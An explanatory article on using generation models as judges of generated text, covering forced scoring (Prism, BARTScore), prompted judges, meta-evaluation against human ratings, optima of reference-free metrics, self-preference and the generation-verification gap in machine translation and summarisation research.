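# Using a generation model to judge generated text: circularity, self-preference and whether better models make better metrics

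## How can a model that writes text also score it?

Generation models write translations, summaries and answers to questions, and researchers increasingly use models of the same kind to grade the results. The model that writes the text is called the generator, and the model that scores or compares texts is called the judge. Both are neural networks that learned to predict text from very large collections of it. Many are the large language models behind chatbots, and sometimes one model does both jobs. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as a standard tool for evaluating machine translation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combines language-model judges with other automatic scores to rank the entries in the field's yearly competition, held at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

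The circularity concern is that a judge that does the same task as the generators may make the same mistakes, in which case its scores add no independent evidence about their quality. The opposing view, the shared-advances idea, is that whatever makes a model better at writing a translation also makes it better at recognising a good one, so progress in generation should carry over to evaluation. The strength of either argument depends on how a generator produces a score and how that score can be checked.

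### Word overlap and its limits

A sentence can have dozens of correct translations, and an open question to a chatbot has no single right answer to compare against. Human ratings remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Developers who change a system every day need a metric, which is any automatic procedure that scores the quality of a text or a system.

BLEU was the usual metric in machine translation from 2002 onwards. It needs at least one reference, which is a human-written example of a good output. BLEU measures the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short.

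Word overlap with reference translations is a crude measure of quality. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) shows this with an 18-token sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami. BLEU checks word order only within short runs of words, so there were at least 40,320 ways to shuffle the sentence without lowering its score. Two of its words matched nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not have lowered the score either. BLEU also gives no credit for good paraphrases, such as "will not attend" in one translation where the reference had "boycott". In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the entry that human raters placed first came sixth of seven by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had edited its output, but the editing improved the translations and the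 BLEU score did not reflect it.

### Forced scoring

A generator writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. To score a text that someone else wrote, the software instead feeds in that text token by token and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This method, called forced scoring or force-decoding, produces a list of probabilities rather than new text.

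To get one number from the list, take the average log-probability. For an input x and an output y of n tokens,

H(y | x) = (1/n) · [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)]

The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Dividing by n keeps a long sentence from scoring worse merely because it is long.

Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, built a metric called Prism on this formula, and it matched or beat the other metrics of its day in nearly every language they tested. In its main version, x is the human reference and y is the translation being scored. The model is a translation system for 39 languages, which they used to "translate" from a language into itself. They chose it over the more obvious option, a model trained to paraphrase, because such a model learns to change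 the wording, and a metric should give its highest score to an exact copy of the reference. They trained Prism only on pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, without human quality ratings.

In the paper's worked example, the reference is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The table gives the scores of five possible outputs, along with their scores on a sentence-level version of BLEU (out of 100).

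| Output | Costliest token | Average log-probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | "went", -0.26 | -0.13 | 100.0 |
| "Jason attended the University of Madrid." | "attended", -2.01 | -0.57 | 41.1 |
| "Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid." | "will", -9.77 | -0.99 | 70.8 |
| "Jason went to school at the University of Berlin." | "Berlin", -10.34 | -1.06 | 78.3 |
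| "Jason went school at University of Madrid." | "school", -7.21 | -1.43 | 35.5 |

The Berlin sentence has eleven tokens, counting the full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. Ten of them have log-probabilities between -0.08 and -0.26, while "Berlin" has -10.34, which with natural logarithms is about one chance in 31,000. The total is -11.69, an average of -1.06 per token. In the valid paraphrase, "attended" has a log-probability of -2.01, roughly one chance in seven, and the next word is also a little unexpected, but the eight tokens total only -4.59, an average of -0.57. Prism therefore scores the paraphrase well above the sentence with the wrong city. BLEU ranks them the other way round because "Berlin" is one mismatch among many matches, while "attended" breaks up several runs of matching words.

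The paraphrase still scores below the exact copy, though nothing is wrong with it. Forced scoring measures how predictable a text is to a particular model, so it tracks quality only to the extent that better texts are more predictable. This matters for circularity because a generator writes by choosing tokens it gives high probability, so its own output will tend to score well whether or not it is good.

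Omissions are also hard to score. A missing word has no probability, so the penalty falls on a neighbouring word (in the last row, the penalty for the missing "to" falls on "school"). Thompson and Post noticed that the model penalised outputs less for dropping some of the meaning than for adding to it. They therefore scored in both directions, the output given the reference and the reference given the output, and averaged the two.

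Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, applied the same idea with another model. Instead of training a translator from scratch, they took BART, an existing general-purpose text model, and added up its log-probabilities with equal weight on each token. They argued that earlier neural metrics had used such models only to turn words into vectors for comparison, and had discarded the component trained to predict the next word. BART is also not tied to paraphrase, so the input can be a whole article and the output its summary. Users can assess different qualities by changing which text is the input and which is the output. The probability of the generated summary given the article can be used to assess faithfulness, and the probability of a human reference summary given the generated one can be used to assess how much of the important content it covers. The scores are sensitive to small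 changes in the text. Adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text raised the correlation with human ratings by three percentage points on German-to-English.

### The prompted verdict

Once models could follow written instructions, researchers could use a simpler method and ask the model for a score. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, reasoned that a model able to translate might also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. The prompt for their metric, GEMBA, names the two languages and asks for a score from 0 to 100, explaining that 0 means no meaning preserved and 100 means perfect meaning and grammar. It then gives the source sentence, a human reference and the translation under test, each labelled, and ends with "Score:", after which the model writes a number. Other versions ask for one to five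 stars or one of five verbal labels.

The score is itself generated text, which has some odd consequences. GPT-4 answered mostly in multiples of five. It gave a score of 95 to 53% of about 107,000 translated segments when the prompt included a reference, and to about 61% when it didn't. Prompted scores therefore distinguish poorly between two decent translations of the same sentence. When a model occasionally returned something other than a valid score, Kocmi and Federmann asked again with more randomness until it gave one.

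A judge can also choose between two outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the judge a question and two chatbot answers and asked which was better, allowing a tie. Comparison suits small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if both verdicts favoured the same answer.

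A judge's scores may not match its choices in direct comparisons. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it compares the two. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

Another kind of prompt asks the judge to mark each faulty stretch of a translation and rate how serious the fault is, instead of giving an overall grade. Ordinary code then turns the marks into a score. Popov and colleagues tested several such prompts on one model, GPT-5.2, and compared its marks with those of professional linguists. They used F1, a measure that combines the share of the linguists' errors that the judge found with the share of the judge's own marks that were right. Changing only the instructions moved F1 between 27.0 and 39.3. A prompted judge is therefore a model together with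 a prompt, and a finding about one combination may not hold for another.

The risk of circularity differs between forced scoring and prompting. A forced score comes directly from the probabilities the model would use to write, whereas a prompted model answers a question about the text. A prompted model could therefore, in principle, give a low score to a sentence it would have written itself, but experiments are needed to show whether models do this in practice.

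### References, segments and systems

Both methods can score an output by comparing it with a human reference (reference-based scoring) or by using only the input and the output (reference-free scoring, which translation researchers also call quality estimation). Without a reference, GEMBA uses the same prompt minus one line, while Prism conditions on the source sentence instead, so the model actually translates.

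References cost money. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that many tasks need several per item, because different outputs can be equally good. For dialogue, it is hard to say what a reference would even be. But a reference also gives the judge information that came from a person. In translation, a judge with a reference has to decide whether two texts in the same language mean the same thing. Without a reference, it has to work out for itself what a correct translation would be, which is much closer to the generator's own job, so the circularity concern is strongest for reference-free judges. Among reference-free methods, Ito and colleagues list forced scoring and prompted verdicts as "peer evaluation", together with a third technique in which a model writes a pseudo-reference to replace the human one and an ordinary metric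 measures how similar the output is to it.

At the segment level, a metric scores a single output, typically a sentence or a paragraph, while at the system level it averages scores over a whole test set to rank systems. Averaging largely cancels random errors, as when a judge is too harsh on some sentences and too lenient on others. Even GEMBA's frequent answer of 95 does little harm at the system level, because better systems receive more 95s. But averaging cannot remove an error that consistently raises or lowers a given system's scores, and a judge's preference for its own style would be such an error.

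*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges built on strong language models topped the system-level rankings. At the segment level, older reference-based metrics did better, including one that only counts matching runs of characters.

### Checking the judge against people

Researchers compare automatic judges using meta-evaluation, which measures how well a metric's scores match human judgments, or known correct answers where those exist. In translation, the human judgments often come from professionals who mark errors, with one point typically deducted for a minor error and five for a major one.

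The traditional measure is correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores fit a straight line, and a single unusual system can dominate it. In the 2005 Arabic evaluation, Callison-Burch and colleagues got a squared correlation of 0.14 between BLEU and human ratings of meaning with all seven systems included, and 0.87 without the human-edited entry. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of output pairs that the metric and humans order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

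*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces how translation researchers moved away from Pearson correlation towards agreement on pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human raters name the same winner:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which metric and humans agree on the better system) / (all pairs)

This measure counts a near-tie as much as a clear win, which is harsh when the human ratings barely separate the two systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) describes a less strict version that accounts for the statistical significance of each difference. For single segments, two translations are often equally good, and often both perfect. *Ties Matter* (2023) argues that a metric should earn credit for correctly predicting a tie, and proposes choosing a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. The common measure for chatbot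 answers is simpler. It is agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the proportion of items on which the judge and the human give the same result. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

That comparison is needed because human judgments are noisy and no judge can reach 100%. Popov and colleagues estimated the ceiling for English-to-Russian translation using 300 source texts with two translations each. One professional linguist picked the same winner as the others on 75.3% of the pairs. The figure was 68.0% for fluent bilinguals without translation training and 69.3% for the best arrangement of language-model judges.

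High overall agreement is limited evidence against the circularity concern, because a judge can achieve it while favoring itself. Suppose a judge ranks ten systems, including itself. If it orders the other nine perfectly but moves itself from fifth place to first, it gets four of the 45 pairs wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 91%. Moving itself from last place to first would still give 80%. Self-preference therefore needs a separate test of how the judge ranks particular systems.

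### How closely judge and generator can be related

Such a test also needs a definition of "itself". *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relations between a judge and a model that writes training data for other models, and the same distinctions apply between a judge and the generator it scores.

The writer and the judge are most closely related when they are the same model. In that case, the preferences that shaped the writing also shape the score. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 grade its own answers along with those of other models.

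In the same experiments, GPT-4 graded answers from GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same developer. Models in one family usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so their habits are likely to be correlated even though the models differ.

A model can inherit from another company's model. It may be a fine-tuned version of that model, meaning that developers took the finished network and trained it further, or it may have learned from text that the other model wrote. Li and colleagues deliberately created cases of the second kind by training a small open model from Mistral on answers written by GPT-4o, then having GPT-4o judge the result. Inheritance can also be unintentional. One of the collections on which Yuan and colleagues checked BARTScore consists of summaries written by a fine-tuned BART, so the judge was scoring the output of a model derived from it.

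The most loosely related models have only learned from similar data. Prism is close to this case. Thompson and Post trained it themselves on public translated text, such as European Parliament proceedings and United Nations documents, and used it to score systems that other teams had built, though some of those teams may have trained on the same documents. It is even harder to tell how closely two commercial models are related, since most developers do not disclose what their training data contains or whether another company's model wrote part of it.

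## If a model can recognise the best output, why not have it write the output?

If a judge could reliably pick out the best translation, developers could presumably use it to write that translation and drop the other systems. Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) raised this circularity concern about the reference-free version of Prism in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, asking "why wouldn't we use the scoring model to produce better output?" if its scores are reliable. But if the judge writes worse than the systems it scores, it isn't obvious why anyone should believe its scores.

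### Every reference-free metric has a highest-scoring output

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) turns the concern into a general argument against reference-free metrics. It describes a generator as a scoring function plus a search procedure. The scoring function scores every possible output y for an input x, and the search procedure looks for the output with the highest score. In a translation system, the score is the probability of the text, and the usual search procedure is beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial texts at each step.

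A reference-free metric M(x, y) also assigns a number to an output given the input, so it could serve as the scoring function of a generator. For every input, some output then gets the highest score:

y_M(x) = the output y for which M(x, y) is largest

A system that always returned the output with the highest score under M would win under M however good the other systems were, and research on the task would become research on finding outputs that score highly under M. Reference-based metrics avoid this because their scores also depend on a human-written reference that the systems have no access to. The highest-scoring output under these metrics is roughly a copy of that reference, so no system can look it up.

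This part of the argument follows from logic alone and holds for every reference-free metric. It also applies to people who read a source sentence and a translation and give a mark out of 100, because some translation would get their highest mark. A system that found that translation would be excellent, and nobody would hold this against the raters. The argument counts against a metric only if its highest-scoring outputs are bad, and it matters in practice only if developers can find those outputs. Testing these two conditions requires experiments.

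### What the searches found

Deutsch and colleagues searched for the outputs that score highest under each of three metrics. None of their search procedures uses a reference, so a developer could run any of them in a working system.

The search was easy for Prism-src, the reference-free version of Prism. The researchers ran beam search on the model to generate translations.

QuestEval scores a summary by generating questions and answers from both the article and the summary, then measuring how many of the questions the other text answers correctly. There is no efficient way to generate summaries with it, so researchers considered only summaries made of sentences copied from the article. Their program started with an empty summary and repeatedly added the sentence that raised the score most, until the summary was long enough. This greedy procedure can miss the best combination of sentences,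 but it avoids scoring every combination.

COMET-QE is a network trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality from only the source text and the translation. It cannot generate translations itself, so Deutsch and colleagues used Facebook's entry in the 2019 WMT competition to generate a list of candidates. They then kept the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score, a method called reranking.

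They compared the results with the 2019 competition entries and with two collections of news summaries, from 16 and 25 systems. The search always produced the highest-scoring entry, often by a wide margin. On German to English, the reranked translations had a COMET-QE score of 0.478, 38% higher than the best competition entry's 0.347.

Reference-based metrics showed no matching rise in quality and often scored the optimised outputs as average or worse. For example, BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings and compares a translation with a reference, scored Prism-src's own translations like those of an average system. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words shared with the reference, ranked the summaries chosen to maximise QuestEval among the worst in the larger collection.

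One of the paper's examples is the German sentence "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater." The human translator wrote that the man "only has quite a hangover". But "Kater" also means a cat, and beam search on Prism-src produced "he has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scores this wrong translation at -0.4 and the human one at -1.6. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability per token is about 67% for the wrong translation and 20% for the right one. Another sentence contains the idiom "mit Mann und Maus", meaning with every available means. The literal "with man and mouse" scores -0.4, and a free and correct human translation scores -4.8. Word-for-word translations score higher because they are predictable, and every free choice a human translator makes lowers the probability.

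Human references also scored badly against ordinary systems that had not optimised the metric. On German to English, only one competition entry had a lower Prism-src score than the human translation. Nearly all the summarisation systems beat the human summaries on QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues suspect shared training data is the cause. QuestEval contains a component trained on the same news summaries as the systems it scores, and models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. The problem was milder for COMET-QE, perhaps because its training data included human ratings of human translations.

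One weakness of this evidence is that Deutsch and colleagues used other metrics, not human ratings, to show that the optimised outputs are mediocre. A fair human comparison would have meant rating all the competing systems again, which they could not afford. They also assumed, reasonably for translation, that the human references were better than the systems' outputs. The cat is plainly an error, but two examples cannot show how common such errors are.

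In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) generated up to 200 candidate translations per sentence and used several metrics, including COMET-QE, to choose among them. Human raters usually found the chosen translations better than those from ordinary beam search, but the system with the best metric scores was not always the one they rated highest.

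### Why a useful metric can have a bad optimum

A metric may rank ordinary systems well and still give its highest score to a bad text. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error. A search for the highest score then favours both good texts and texts the metric overrates. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally among the candidates, on average half of the winner's lead in score over the typical candidate is error. A longer search finds larger errors. Reranking limits the damage because a competent system proposed all the candidates, a protection that beam search on Prism-src lacks.

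Generators have the same problem with their own probabilities. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier findings that translation quality falls when beam search keeps too many candidates, and that the single most probable translation is often the empty string. The same probabilities produce good translations when the search is narrow. Even a good generator would therefore fail if developers searched it thoroughly, which weakens the claim that the metric's own model is already the "perfect" system. It also means a judge's worst possible mistake is weak evidence of how well it ranks the outputs that real systems produce.

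### Pseudo-references

Deutsch and colleagues' second argument concerns those ordinary outputs. They propose that scoring an output with a reference-free metric is roughly the same as comparing it with a hidden reference, the metric's own highest-scoring output. If so, a system that wrote "hangover" would lose points for differing from "cat".

To test this, they used the outputs of their searches as pseudo-references. They used an ordinary reference-based metric to measure how similar each competing system's outputs were to these texts, then correlated that similarity with the system's reference-free score. With the similarity measures that gave the strongest results, the average correlations were 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. The table also shows results from a weaker similarity measure for each metric, and the lowest correlation for any language pair or summary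 collection.

| Reference-free metric | Similarity measure | Average correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore (compares word vectors) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Prism-src | BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| COMET-QE | BLEURT | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| QuestEval | QAEval (asks questions drawn from the reference) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| QuestEval | BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.62 |

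We would expect a hidden reference to produce high correlations, but they could also arise without one. Any decent translation makes a usable reference, so similarity to it partly measures quality, as does the reference-free score. If two measures each correlate at 0.97 with true quality and their errors are unrelated, they will correlate at 0.94 with each other.

Shared quality probably isn't the whole explanation. Agrawal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.86 between Prism-src and human ratings of the 2019 systems. If quality were the only link, similarity to the pseudo-reference could not correlate with Prism-src more strongly than that. The comparison is rough because they removed outlier systems first and human ratings are somewhat noisy. It would be cleaner to test whether similarity to the pseudo-reference still predicts the Prism-src score after controlling for human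 ratings. Even if it does, the bias might be too small to change the ranking of systems, and Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that it did.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers should use reference-free metrics as diagnostic tools but not to measure progress, and should spend money on human references instead. For instance, a summary's probability under a language model indicates how fluent the summary is, but nobody should try to maximise that probability, since the language model itself would then count as the most fluent summariser.

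### Cost and complementary errors

Agrawal and colleagues give two answers to their own question. The practical one is that the judge may be too large to deploy, or may offer no efficient way to search for a good output. A model that is too slow to serve every user can still score the roughly 1,600 sentences of a typical competition test set. Reranking 200 candidates takes 200 runs of the judge for each sentence. Comparing every candidate with every other, then picking the one most similar to the rest, takes about 40,000 comparisons per sentence.

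The practical reason for keeping the judge separate is weaker than it was, because developers have found ways to build it into the generator with less computation. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) describes a model that translates and rates its own translations, so reranking no longer needs a separate judge and quality doesn't suffer. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses quality scores while the translation is still being written. Its judge rates each token from the preceding text alone. On English to German, those ratings correlated twice as strongly with human judgments as the translation model's log-probabilities did.

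The other answer is that the judge may have information that the systems lack. A judge might translate clumsily but know idioms well. Its own translations would be worse than those of a fluent system, but it could still detect that the fluent system had written "cat" where the source meant "hangover". Its usefulness as a judge depends on whether its errors differ from those of the systems. Agrawal and colleagues report cases in which a judge ranked systems correctly although its own translations were worse on average.

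### The generation-verification gap

More generally, a good judge might be a poor writer because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Filling in a Sudoku grid takes some work, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them the generation-verification gap.

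Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give it a precise definition. A generator f writes many responses to each question, and a verifier g, which may be the same model, scores them. The researchers discard the low-scoring responses and measure how much better the rest are:

gap(f, g) = (average quality of f's responses that g keeps) − (average quality of all f's responses)

If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of those the verifier keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. A positive gap means the verifier's scores contain information about quality that the generator did not use when writing. An accurate generator leaves little room for improvement (at most one percentage point if it is right 99% of the time), so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest improvement possible.

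The study sampled 128 responses per question from a range of open models and had the models verify their own work. On mathematics problems, filtering responses by these verdicts improved the accuracy of medium and large models when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. The smallest models gained almost nothing. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 was right in 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The smaller versions gained nothing, which suggests that a task can be simple to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular model to verify.

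On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, even though the largest Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a fact as to recall it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) dispute this in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a drug named Hoibalbali that cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. In most cases the gap closed with more training, and Davidson and colleagues think the models Song and colleagues tested had already passed through that stage for most of the trivia. They also found similar gaps in commercial models on facts with little coverage on the web. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final score of a basketball game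 from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted the true one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores. They are still relevant to judging. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, GPT-5.4 would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

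The two papers also differ in where the candidates come from. Song and colleagues had each verifier choose among responses a model had written, so a model verifying its own work cannot choose an answer it never produces. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates themselves. A model judging other systems is also given candidates from elsewhere, and these may include the right answer even if the model would not produce it. A judge may therefore be more useful for evaluating other systems than for improving its own output. This partly answers the circularity concern, because a model may recognise an excellent output that it would never have found.

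Verifying an output isn't always easier than generating it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between the two tasks: gaps in factual recall, where an answer can be traced to training data; computational gaps, as in Sudoku; and aesthetic gaps, where quality is hard to measure objectively. Much of the quality of a translation or summary seems closer to the aesthetic kind. Davidson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models generated good outputs that they could not understand well, and they leave open why generation is easier on some tasks and verification on others.

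### Equivalent in theory, unequal in practice

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on summaries and a mathematical result that bears on the equivalence between metrics and generators. It compares two ways of using human preferences between pairs of texts. A developer can train the generator on the preferences directly, or first train a judge on them and then train the generator on the judge's verdicts. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, both methods end with the same generator, because the judge learned only from the same preferences and has no extra information to add.

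In practice, training the generator on a judge's rankings worked better than training it directly on the preference data. Both approaches started from the same model and used the same preference data and training method. With the judge, the generator wrote 25 summaries per post, the judge ranked them, and the generator trained on the best and worst. This beat direct training by 10 to 12 points in win rate. GPT-4o decided which summaries won, so this evidence also comes from a model judge, but a statistical measure that did not involve GPT-4o also favoured training with the judge.

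After testing several explanations, they favour the one that a judge is simpler to learn than a generator. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a generator has to know the right direction at every point. In line with this, a judge much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the summariser.

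If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When the summaries were only two words long, the advantage was about one point. When quality was measured by word overlap with a particular human reference, there was no advantage. To judge outputs accurately by that measure, a model would need to have memorised the reference, and it could then write the reference out itself, so the circularity concern is fully justified in that case.

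Deutsch and colleagues are right that every reference-free metric corresponds mathematically to some generator. But developers still have to find that generator, and for long texts this may be much harder than building the metric.

### Using up the gap

A judge becomes less useful for evaluating a generator once developers have used it to improve that generator. Reranking discards the candidates that the judge scores low for each output. Training on the judge's verdicts permanently changes the generator, so that it stops writing many of the outputs the judge would have rejected.

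Song and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They had Qwen-1.5 models answer mathematics problems, mark their own answers, and train on the ones marked correct, then repeated the cycle. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to produce even one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

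After such training, the errors that remain are mostly those the judge cannot detect. The judge may therefore be nearly useless for evaluating that system, even if it is informative about systems built without it. A stronger judge can widen the gap again. When Song and colleagues used different models as generator and verifier, the gap was larger with more capable verifiers and smaller with more capable generators.

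### Can a model's judgment justify a model's output?

All these replies treat the judge's reliability as something to measure. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) raises the more radical objection that a model's verdict cannot justify a model's output, however good the model is. The paper makes this argument about agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results.

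Romanchuk and Bondar say that a claim has warrant, meaning a proper ground for believing it, if valid rules of inference connect it to observations. A further step adds warrant only if it brings in new observations or new rules that someone has validated from outside. Suppose an agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is just another language model, and the tool returns the text "High risk". The software files this alongside sensor readings and database records, as if someone had observed it. They call this semantic laundering, because a guess has gained the standing of an observation by passing through an interface.

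They state a theorem that circular justification is unavoidable if the software treats the agent's statements and the tool's results as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets a language model's statements affect which claims it accepts. They conclude that evaluation by a language model is "structurally unsound" when the judge and the agent work in the same way and the software does not keep their statements apart from observations. In their view, a more capable judge would not help, because it would still produce claims rather than observations.

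The theorem follows from its assumptions, but it depends mostly on the second one. Software that accepts a model's guess as an observation is already treating the guess as better supported than it is. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the result does not cover every design, and that software can avoid the problem by labelling model outputs as generated. A program that checks a Sudoku grid would also meet their standard, because anyone can verify the rules it applies.

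Meta-evaluation provides what their account requires. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of translations and the judge picks the same winner in 800. The people's choices are new observations, made without the judge, and they show how often its verdicts are right by human standards. Its verdict on another pair of the same kind is then evidence of known strength, like the result of a medical test with a known error rate. Human labels are especially relevant because the quality of a translation is largely a matter of how competent readers judge it.

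Romanchuk and Bondar might reply that an 80% success rate is not a validated rule, since their examples of such rules are mathematical derivations, verified algorithms and axioms. But by that standard, medical tests and weather forecasts would also lack warrant. The standard also fits poorly with their own premise that a claim's standing depends on its connection to the facts and not on how convincing the reasoning looks, because a measured success rate is such a connection. If a better model agrees with people more often, its verdicts are better evidence, so the claim that capability makes no difference holds only for judges that nobody has checked.

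The objection still applies where human evidence is missing. An untested judge gives no independent support, and testing it against another model only raises the same question about that model. Even a well-tested judge has been tested only on the kinds of text and system in the sample. Applying it to a new system assumes that it will make about as many mistakes there, and of the same kinds. That assumption is least safe when the new system is closely related to the judge or when its developers have optimised it for the judge's scores. Human labels for ordinary translations, for example, give little warning of the mistakes a judge will make on translations optimised for its scores.

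## Can a model rank systems that write better than it does?

Machine translation researchers first tested whether a model can rank systems that translate better than it does in two studies of the Prism metric, in 2020 and 2021. Both used the translations and human ratings from the 2019 WMT competition, which covered 18 language pairs, counting each direction separately, with about a dozen systems per pair. The data suited this test because the model behind Prism translated much worse than the best systems in nearly all of these pairs.

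### A mediocre translator as a leading metric

Thompson and Post trained their model on 99.8 million sentence pairs. Training took about nine days on one rented machine and cost about $13,000. They had the model translate the competition's test sets and compared its BLEU scores with those of the best entries. From English to German it scored 38.1 and the best entry 44.9, a gap of 6.8 points. From Chinese to English the gap was about 19 points. The model beat the best entry in only one language pair, German to Czech, by 1.7 points.

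They then used this model as a metric, scoring each competition entry against the human reference. At the segment level, Prism tied for first in all seven language pairs with English as the target. In the other eleven, it significantly outperformed every earlier metric in seven and tied for first in three. It fell short only on English to Gujarati, because the training data contained no Gujarati. On Chinese to English, where the model was furthest behind among the languages it had learned, its Kendall's tau was 0.438, so it agreed with the human raters on about 72% of some 31,000 comparisons between two translations.

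Strong systems are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones, so Thompson and Post also looked at only the four best entries in each language pair. Prism's scores correlated positively with the human ratings in all 18 pairs. BLEU's correlation was negative in five, where it tended to score the better systems lower. A correlation over four systems can be high or low by chance, so the individual values mean little, but a positive result in all 18 pairs is harder to explain by chance.

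Although the model didn't need to be an excellent translator, learning to translate seems to have helped. Thompson and Post applied the same scoring method to mBART, which had learned to restore damaged text within single languages. mBART's training used 32 times as many processors as Prism's and took about twice as long, but its tau on English to German was 0.302, compared with 0.427 for Prism.

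### What the reference contributed

Prism-src and the reference-based version, Prism-ref, use the same model, so the difference between their results shows how much the reference helps. The table gives the segment-level tau of both versions for seven of the 18 pairs.

| Language pair | Model's BLEU minus best entry's | Tau with reference | Tau with source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Czech | +1.7 | 0.458 | 0.444 |
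| English to Kazakh | -2.5 | 0.531 | 0.507 |
| English to German | -6.8 | 0.427 | 0.402 |
| Lithuanian to English | -7.8 | 0.382 | 0.356 |
| French to German | -8.6 | 0.426 | 0.316 |
| Chinese to English | -19.3 | 0.438 | 0.336 |
| Gujarati to English | -24.5 | 0.313 | 0.102 |

The reference significantly improved the results in every pair except German to Czech, the only pair in which the model translated better than the systems it was judging. All the entries in that pair were unsupervised systems, which learn to translate without seeing any translated sentences. Thompson and Post inferred that the model can judge weaker systems without a reference, and that the reference lets it judge stronger ones. If so, researchers can build a leading metric without first building a leading translation system.

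They also considered whether the human ratings favoured Prism-ref. For translations into English, raters had compared each output with the reference, which could help a metric that does the same. But raters for the other languages compared outputs with the source sentence, and using the reference still improved Prism's results.

The inference about stronger and weaker systems rests on one language pair, and the contrast is small. Adding the reference raised tau by 0.014 for German to Czech, which was not significant, and by 0.024 for English to Kazakh, which was. The unsupervised systems may also have made cruder mistakes that were easy to detect without a reference, whether or not the judging model translated better than they did.

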